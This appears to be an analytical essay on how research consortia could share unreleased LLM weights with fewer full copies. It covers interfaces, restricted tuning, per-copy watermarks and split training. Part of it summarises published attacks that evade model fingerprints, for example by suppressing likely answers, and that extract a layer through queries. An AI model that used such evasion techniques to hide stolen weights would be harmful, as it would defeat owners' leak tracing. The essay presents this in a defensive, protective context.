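*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, who said a leak was "bound to happen". Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the 40 companies had access, and argued that each added person made a leak more likely. His argument matches the simple model, but the incident doesn't support it very well. The outsiders got in through a contractor that Anthropic used to test its models, and could have done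 so even if the list of companies had been much shorter.

A project with a single holder still has some risk, because the developer can make mistakes of its own. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) found unpublished Anthropic documents in an unsecured data store, including details of a model the company had not yet announced. According to Anthropic's description, the store contained no weights.

### What silence can show

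None of these cases involves OpenGPT-X, EuroLLM, TrustLLM, OpenEuroLLM or LLM-jp. That is mildly reassuring, but even a perfect record would be only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the five projects had held unreleased weights for a combined twelve years without a loss. If each project had ten holders, and each holder had a 1% chance of a loss per year, there would still be about a 30% chance of a record that clean. Even if each project's risk were 22% a year, the chance would be about 5%.

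The public record is also incomplete. The public learned of a 2023 breach at OpenAI through press reports, and the company had not confirmed the details when ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* covered it. A university consortium attracts far fewer journalists, and it might not know that a theft had happened, since a computing centre's login records don't necessarily show which files someone copied.

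Publication makes a theft or leak even harder to detect, because a stolen copy of the final version is identical to the one everybody else has. An intermediate checkpoint or an unreleased base model would be easier to recognise, but outsiders would still have to know that nobody had authorised its release. A leak could look much like argo11's upload of LLM-jp checkpoints to a personal Hugging Face account, although nothing suggests that this upload was a leak.

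## How could a consortium share a model with fewer copies?

Most partners could do their work without a copy of the weights. With tools that computing centres already use, a ten-partner project could probably cut the number of organisations that have a full copy from ten to two, or even one. Researchers are also testing two methods that are more ambitious, but neither suits a research consortium very well yet. One hides a different mark in each partner's copy so that a leak can be traced, and the other splits the model so that no partner has all of it.

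Suppose two of the ten partners train the model, three tune it, and five test it or build applications. One of the training partners runs the computer, so there is no outside operator to count. If the project sends the weights to everyone, ten organisations have a full copy.

### Testing through an interface

The easiest way to reduce the number of copies is to stop giving them to the five testing and application partners. A training partner runs the model on its own machine, and these five send it text and receive answers. This leaves five organisations with copies.

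In multiple-choice tests, evaluators often compare the probabilities that the model gives to each option, so the interface has to return those as well as the answers. Queries can reveal a little about the weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that stole one layer of a model with a limited number of queries, though one layer is much less than a full copy.

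The host has to load each new checkpoint and set aside processors for the service, which is a much bigger burden for a 172B model than for a 22B one. The other partners also have to trust the host with their text. A hospital that can't send patient records to another organisation would need its own copy or have to wait for the release.

However, hosting can save small partners money. According to 黒橋, few Japanese researchers have the processors and experience to run open models themselves. NII is therefore considering a service that would let academics across the country chat with its models, process large batches of data and train specialised versions on their own data. The service is meant for convenience, but a consortium could use the same arrangement to avoid sending out copies.

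### Tuning inside the training centre

The three tuning partners can bring their examples to the training machine and tune the model there. If the testing partners also use the model through an interface, only two organisations have copies. If the second training partner also works on the first one's machine, only one has a copy.

Partners with ordinary accounts could still download the weights, so the centre could run the tuning jobs itself. A partner would submit its data and settings, a program would load the weights from a folder that the partner can't open, and the partner would get back test results or an adapter. Debugging would be slower, because the partner's engineers couldn't examine the weights directly, and tuning jobs might have to compete with training for processors.

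OpenEuroLLM already shares its training text in a partly similar way, keeping read-only copies of datasets on several European supercomputers so that users don't each have to store their own. Doing the same with checkpoints would reduce duplication but wouldn't prevent users from downloading them.

### Named access with an end date

A project can also limit access to named people and set a date when their access ends. The same number of partners may still have the weights at some point, but for less time.

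Suppose the project lasts twelve months, each tuning partner needs the weights for three months, and each testing partner needs them for one. Open sharing gives 10 × 12 = 120 partner-months of access. With end dates, the total is

2 × 12 + 3 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 38

The reduction is reliable only if the partners use the weights on the training machine.

The main drawback is administrative work, since someone has to approve extensions, for example when a journal's reviewers ask for another experiment months after a researcher's access has ended.

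### A different mark in each copy

If a partner must have its own copy, the project can hide a watermark in it. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) tested this in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, using five models with about 7 to 30 billion weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which parts of the model, called experts, process each token. The method encodes the watermark in those choices.

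Each recipient's code has 16 symbols, and each symbol has four possible values. The owner trains 64 small adapters once, one for each value of each symbol. To make a copy, the owner merges the 16 adapters that match the recipient's code into the weights. Each symbol has a secret phrase, and when the owner puts that phrase in a prompt, the router picks an expert that reveals the symbol's value.

There are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible codes. For the 7B model, training the adapters took 1.3 hours on one processor, and making each copy took less than a second. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes another way to mark each user's copy without retraining the model.

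Liu and colleagues read every symbol of the code correctly in 50 copies of each model when they had the weights. When they could see only the model's text answers, as they would if a thief ran it behind a website, they recovered the whole code in 234 of 240 trials.

The marked copies kept 96.9% of the original models' accuracy on average, but the losses were uneven. One 16B model fell from 67.4% to 62.7% on school mathematics problems. Such losses would be a nuisance for partners who evaluate the model, especially as each would be testing a slightly different version.

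Recipients can try to obscure the marks by averaging their copies. With 100 copies in circulation, the method identified every member of groups of up to 20. With 10,000 copies, it did so only for groups of up to five, but a ten-partner consortium is unlikely to need that many copies. A thief can also delete experts that the model seldom uses. Deleting a quarter of them left only 69% to 77% of the symbols readable from the router's choices, although the owner could still recover all the symbols by comparing the weights with the original.

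This method would suit LLM-jp-4's mixture-of-experts models. A project could train models that use all their weights for every token to give unusual answers to secret questions. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 24,576 such question-and-answer pairs without significantly reducing its performance. A version trained on 8,192 pairs still gave more than 60% of the secret answers after they tuned it on other data.

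To trace leaks, the owner gives each copy a different random selection of the pairs. In a test with 2,048 copies and three cooperating recipients, tracing was almost perfect once there were more than 2,048 pairs in total, or about 500 per copy. The number of pairs that guarantees the owner can identify at least one member of a group grows in proportion to

2ᴷ × Kᴷ⁺¹ × log(N/δ)

where K is the largest group, N is the number of copies, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Extra copies make little difference because N is inside the logarithm. But preparing for groups of five instead of three raises the guaranteed number about 770 times.

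A determined host can defeat many of these marks. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten schemes, including the one with secret questions. They evaded eight every time, and the other two in 94% and 65% of attempts. One attack blocks the model's most likely answers so that the secret answer never appears.

These attacks protect someone who runs a stolen model behind a website, because that person controls what the owner sees. They help much less when someone posts the file online, as happened with Meta's LLaMA, because the owner can then download the model and run it without interference.

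Marks can also survive when several partners tune a model in turn. In a test reported in *LineageMark* (2026), four users marked the same 1.3B-parameter model one after another. All four marks remained fully readable after five kinds of lightweight tuning, and more than 90% readable when each weight was compressed to four bits.

Marking copies doesn't reduce the number of holders. A mark identifies the copy that escaped, but not whether the partner leaked it or a hacker stole it. It also doesn't always rule out a leak by the organisation that issued the copy. *ZK-Trace* (2026), which describes a tracing scheme for models that detect satellite navigation interference, acknowledges that the issuer also has every marked copy and could have leaked the same file. In a consortium, the issuer would probably be a training partner. According to *BlackCATT* (2026), a participant in joint training could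 also leak an earlier version with weaker protection, so a consortium would have to mark its copies well from the start.

Marks would be most useful alongside the negligence rule that Varian recommends, because a consortium can hardly make a careless partner pay without knowing whose copy leaked.

### Training in which nobody has the whole model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, so different participants can each hold a few consecutive layers, called a stage. Each stage sends its results to the next, and a participant never needs the other stages' weights.

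Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used this method to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, in seven stages. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics processors, joined the run over the internet and trained the model on 500 billion tokens. The result was close to that of a conventional training run, but the system was only 63% as efficient, so the same training would need about 1.6 times as much computing power.

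Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever had the full weights, which seems true of the contributors but probably not of Pluralis Research, the company behind the run. Pluralis operated the first and last stages, and its machines averaged the weights within each stage and saved the checkpoints, so it could apparently have put the whole model together. A consortium that copied this design would still have one holder of the full weights.

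A contributor could also leave and rejoin under different names until it had collected every stage. Long and colleagues estimate its chance of success as roughly

(p × R × T)ˢ

where p is its share of the machines, R is the number of duplicates of each stage, T is the number of time steps over which it can try, and S is the number of stages. With invented values of p = 1%, R = 5, T = 10 and S = 7, the chance is about 0.8%.

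Their solution is to keep changing the pieces so that those from different times don't fit together. Suppose that V is the last set of weights in one stage and U is the first set in the next. The system picks a random matrix M that it can reverse, then replaces V with VM and U with M⁻¹U. The model behaves as before, because

VM × M⁻¹U = VU

But the new V doesn't fit the old U. With the same invented values, the estimated chance of collecting a matching set falls to about 0.0014%. In a test with a 1B model, repairing a mismatched set took at least 60% as much computing power as training the model from scratch.

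Long and colleagues tested this method only on small models in single-machine simulations. It would also address the wrong problem for most consortia, because their members can't easily rejoin under false names. The greater danger is that partners take their pieces at the same moment, when the pieces still fit together, and combine them.

Larger tests have been brief. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 100B model that the company Macrocosmos split into 16 stages and trained on 48 processors in five American data centres. It stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. At that speed, training on the 2.1 trillion tokens used for LLM-jp's 172B model would have taken more than seven years, though more processors would have shortened this. Macrocosmos apparently rented all the processors itself, so it could also have collected all the pieces of the model. Pluralis' *What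 is Agora?* lists a 13B run in September 2026, but this was a systems test on 62.4 billion tokens, less than 2% of the number used to train EuroLLM-22B.

A model can be trained at several sites without being split between them. According to Cruz, every participant had the full model in three other internet-based projects, INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B. In this kind of training, each site works on different text and the sites regularly combine their changes. This may appeal to a consortium with several supercomputers, such as OpenEuroLLM, because the sites exchange data less often than with a split model, but it gives every site a full copy of the weights.

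Both approaches are still far from the scale of the largest models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates a roughly 1,000-fold gap in computing power between the largest internet-trained models and centralised training. Supercomputing centres have faster connections than home users, so a consortium might lose less efficiency.

### Counting the copies

| Arrangement for the ten partners | Organisations with a full copy | Main cost |
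|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives the weights | 10 | None |
| Everyone receives a marked copy | 10 | Slightly different models |
| Named access with end dates | Up to 10, but fewer at once | Administration |
| Tuning only inside the training centre | 7 | Slower debugging |
| Testing and applications only through an interface | 5 | Processors for the service |
| Interface and tuning inside the centre | 2 | Both of the above |
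| The same, with both training partners on one machine | 1 | Dependence on one site |
| The same, with the model split between the training partners | 0, or 1 if someone stores complete checkpoints | Much less efficient training |

A consortium could go from ten copies to two with little new technology. Removing the last full copy takes a new training system, and with the model split among them, the partners would also have to run it together for every test and tuning job. Someone would still have to assemble the full model for publication.

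If the five training and tuning partners each have four people with ordinary accounts, 20 people can download even a single copy unless the centre blocks direct access to the weights.

### The case for sharing anyway

Some research needs the weights themselves. 黒橋 describes a study of how LLM-jp-3 models learn to handle both Japanese and English. The researchers examined five model sizes at 16 checkpoints each, using tools that separate a model's internal activity into more readable features. They found that the models first learned the two languages separately and later connected them. They couldn't have done this through a text interface alone. They could have run their tools inside a training centre, but with 80 sets of weights to study, restrictions there might have slowed them considerably.

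The largest of those models had only 3.7 billion weights, so NII would gain little by guarding them. A consortium could share its small models freely and restrict only the largest.

Tuning researchers have similar needs because they often try many versions and look inside the ones that fail. Safety researchers may need the weights too. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help someone run a harmful service.

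Openness also lets outsiders check the work. If they can test checkpoints during training, as with OpenEuroLLM's Prelude, they might catch a mistake like LLM-jp's badly chosen training constant before a project has used its whole computing budget.

Small projects may also have better uses for their resources. In March 2026, OpenEuroLLM said it still needed more computing power for its final models. If it used split training at 63% efficiency, it would lose more than a third of its computing power to protect a model it planned to give away. That wouldn't be worth it, especially when keeping a list of people with access and setting a few end dates would cost almost nothing.

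### What stronger models would need

If a model were clearly better than anything the public could download, the partners would have good reason to keep the weights at one or two sites, test through an interface and tune without exporting anything. They would need to agree on this before training began, since they couldn't be sure of getting copies back later.

Consortia may end up keeping fewer copies anyway as models get larger. The EUROPA consortium's planned model would need more than ten processors with 80 GB of memory each just to run, so a shared service would be the practical choice for most small partners.

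The published plans focus on computing power and performance. In its March 2026 update, OpenEuroLLM said it wanted to use several supercomputers to avoid depending on one. The update didn't mention protecting the weights, though a short progress report wouldn't normally include security rules.

Beyond its 305B model, Japan's NII wants to become a centre for research on AI safety and security, including misuse and resistance to attack, by March 2029. 黒橋 doesn't mention protecting unreleased weights as part of this. Such protection may not be needed much at present, since the LLM-jp-4 models released in April 2026 score about the same on average as two small open models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. But NII also wants to link national AI projects around the world, and is discussing research cooperation with institutes in Thailand, Cambodia and Iceland. If this cooperation led to a jointly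 trained model, the partners would have to decide who could keep a copy.

For several countries building a frontier model together, that decision would be much harder. With a single host there would be only one copy, but the host could cut off the other countries. If every country had a copy, none would depend on the host, but the model could be stolen from more places.

Splitting the model is a possible compromise. Five countries could divide it into five pieces and each store two neighbouring pieces, so that every piece exists twice. The project could then lose any one country without losing part of the model, and at least three countries would have to cooperate to assemble it. But no country could inspect or tune the whole model alone, and nobody has yet trained a frontier model this way. A single host with staff from all five countries would be easier to set up, provided the host had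 agreed in advance to give the others access through an interface.
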